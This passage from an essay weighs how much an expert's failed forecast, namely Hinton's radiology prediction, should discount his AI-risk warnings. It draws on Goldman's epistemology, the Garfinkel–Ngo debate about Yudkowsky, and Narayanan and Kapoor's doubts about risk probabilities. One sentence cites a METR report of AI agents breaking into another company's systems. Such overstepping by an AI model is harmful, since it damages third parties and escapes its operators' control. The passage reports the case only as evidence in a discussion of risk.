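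Hinton's main hit was his long support for neural networks when they were unpopular. It doesn't fit neatly into the table because it was never a dated forecast, but Goldman thinks this sort of success is hard to achieve by luck. Suppose reliable scientists who back an unpopular method are right half the time, and unreliable ones a tenth of the time. The hit would then be five times as probable from a reliable scientist, which would exactly cancel the effect of the miss in the example and return the probability that he is reliable to 0.7.

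A listener shouldn't count Hinton's correct prediction about neural networks twice. Most people trust him because he was right about them, so their initial trust already reflects that success. Someone who starts with high trust because of his Nobel Prize can't then use neural networks to offset his failed radiology forecast. They can still say that the neural network prediction is closer in subject to his warning than the radiology forecast is.

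### What do other experts add?

Hinton's mistake matters less if a second scientist gives the same warning, but only if the second opinion is at least partly independent of his. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so their agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are. He shows that a colleague who sometimes disagrees with the first expert also adds no evidence if the colleague is just as likely to agree when the expert is wrong as when the expert is right.

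In the worked example, adding a second speaker who was equally reliable and fully independent would raise belief from 11.4% to 24%. If the first speaker then turned out to have missed a forecast, belief would fall only to 15.9%. If the second speaker only repeated the first, belief would be 11.4% before the miss and 7.2% after it, the same as with one speaker. Bengio, Russell and Hinton are somewhere between these cases, since they have worked on different things but know one another's arguments well.

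Goldman's point applies to sceptics too. When many executives repeat that Hinton was wrong about radiologists, the repetition adds no evidence that AI is safe. They may also have a financial interest in saying so, and such interests can have a large effect on what people conclude. Goldman cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

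### Can people check the arguments instead?

If a listener can check an argument completely, the speaker's record doesn't matter. Someone who has verified every step of a mathematician's new proof doesn't need to know whether the earlier ones were sound. Hinton's supporters could argue that his record doesn't matter either, since he has explained the reasons for his warning in public.

But laypeople can check only some of those reasons. Anyone can read METR's report on the attack on Hugging Face and see that AI agents broke into another company's systems. Judging whether far more capable systems would do something worse takes specialist knowledge. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 paper on Goldman's question, calls it "extremely unpromising" for laypeople to settle such an issue themselves, because experts are better trained.

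Goldman suggests that laypeople can learn which expert knows more by watching them argue. If one expert keeps answering the other's objections and the other never manages to reply, that is some evidence that the first has more expertise, even for someone who can't tell whether the answers are right. But a polished speaker can seem better informed than a more knowledgeable opponent.

One complaint in the AI researcher Ben Garfinkel's 2022 essay, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, was that even readers who can follow each step of an argument may not notice what it leaves out. Eliezer Yudkowsky had begun to write as if AI were virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel worried that newcomers to the field were accepting this because of who had written it. He thought they should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had thought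 about the subject for a long time.

Garfinkel's evidence included several old forecasts:

- In 1999, at about the age of 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and thought people would almost certainly misuse it. Garfinkel reads this as a prediction of extinction by default.
- In 2001, he thought his own small team would probably build an AI that surpassed humans by around 2008 or 2010.
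- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a small group with little computing power to make a breakthrough, after which its AI would improve itself and transform the world very quickly.

The nanotechnology forecast comes closer to a failed, dated prophecy of extinction than anything Hastings-Woodhouse found, although it wasn't about AI. AI progress since 2008 has also depended on enormous computing power, contrary to what Yudkowsky expected. Garfinkel added that Yudkowsky had presented his arguments in the early 2010s as nearly decisive, although they assumed a sudden take-off that many researchers later doubted.

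Garfinkel described his examples of Yudkowsky's mistakes as cherry-picked and said that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. He later admitted that he hadn't shown how to weigh these mistakes against Yudkowsky's long experience, and said he should have either defended his main claim properly or dropped it.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that people with cleaner records have often avoided making big claims. He wrote that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for someone who opens up a new field. In his view, listeners should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still give Yudkowsky's ideas a lot of weight, because deference is mainly useful for finding out which ideas deserve attention.

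Garfinkel replied that the first person to take a neglected theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, because having original ideas and giving accurate probabilities are different abilities. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, or may have adopted them first because they were willing to be confident before the evidence came in. But he agreed that pioneers' views usually deserve some extra weight, since they have thought about the subject for longer.

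Garfinkel and Ngo can both be right about Hinton. His work on neural networks is a good reason to examine his argument about subgoals, and the radiology forecast doesn't weaken that reason much. The forecast is more relevant to whether anyone should adopt his 10% figure, because nobody can check that figure by examining the argument.

### When does the discount change a decision?

Rohin Shah, another researcher in the discussion, thought Ngo's view suited researchers better than people who have to act. Someone dividing money between AI safety and pandemic prevention needs a probability. If AI were 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that could do the same would be worth only a ten-thousandth as much as if AI posed no risk, because AI would almost certainly kill everyone anyway. If the risk from AI were 50%, preventing the pandemic would be worth half as much.

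Smaller differences have much less effect. Suppose the danger in the worked example would cause a loss of 1,000 units, in billions of dollars or any other measure of harm, and a precaution would cut the risk by a tenth. The precaution is worth 11.4 units before the miss (0.1 × 11.4% × 1,000) and 7.2 units after it.

| Cost of the precaution | Worth it before the miss? | Worth it after the miss? |
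|---|---|---|
| 4 units | Yes | Yes |
| 9 units | Yes | No |
| 15 units | No | No |

The failed forecast changes the decision only for precautions that cost between 7.2 and 11.4 units. A precaution that costs less than 5 units would be worth taking even if the speaker had never given the warning. If the costs of possible precautions were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000 units, only about one in fifteen would fall between 7.2 and 11.4.

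So a critic who cites the failed radiology prediction to oppose a particular law needs to show that the law's costs fall in that range. An inspection that costs little compared with the harm it might prevent is worth having on either estimate, while a total ban on advanced AI might cost too much on either.

The value of a precaution also depends on whether it works, and a speaker's forecasting record is little evidence of that. Doubts about the precaution can matter as much as doubts about the person who gave the warning. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the precaution will backfire and raise the risk by a tenth instead of cutting it by a tenth. Its expected value then falls by 40%, from 11.4 units to 6.8, which is slightly more than the reduction due to the failed prediction.

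### Should governments use these probabilities at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, would reject this approach for government decisions. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with observations of thousands of smaller impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction from AI has neither a suitable reference class nor a reliable theory, so a probability for it is a guess, even if it looks like a measurement.

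They also doubt that a good track record could make such a guess trustworthy. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Yet under a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the other forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

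This is a problem for Hinton's critics as well as his admirers, because if ordinary forecasts can't show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers, neither can his mistake about radiologists. The problem is smaller for a 10% estimate than for a one-in-a-million one, but nobody has given enough unrelated warnings of AI catastrophe for us to test even a 10% estimate.

The statistician Ronald Meester (2019), in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, raises a similar objection to calculating the probability of guilt in a criminal case, because he sees serious problems with putting numbers on priors. The worked example has the same weakness if anyone takes 7.2% as an estimate of AI risk, but its main result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Whenever reliable speakers are more likely to warn of real dangers than of imaginary ones, and unreliable speakers warn whether or not the danger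 is real, a discounted warning leaves belief between the prior and the level that full trust would justify.

Governments also can't avoid probabilities by not stating them. In the example, an official who refuses to spend 5 units on the precaution is acting as if the danger were less than 5% likely. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof. A government that bans companies from publishing their models takes something valuable from particular people, and it owes them a better reason than an expert's hunch. This is a strong argument against burdensome restrictions, but a much weaker one against safety research or better defences against hacking, which restrict nobody.

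They also worry that if extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, because it would prevent countless future lives, even a tiny risk seems to justify any precaution. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs anything a believer gives up. The track record of the person giving the warning would then not matter, and listeners would have to obey a crank as readily as a Nobel laureate.

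Such reasoning can also support opposite policies. Someone could warn that slowing AI would leave humanity without the medicine it needs to survive some future plague, which would put an infinite loss on both sides. The example avoids this problem by capping the loss at 1,000 units. A government that does the same can take extinction very seriously and still reject precautions that are too expensive or unlikely to work.

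Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the danger is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader added that policies should also do some good if the risk turns out to be high.
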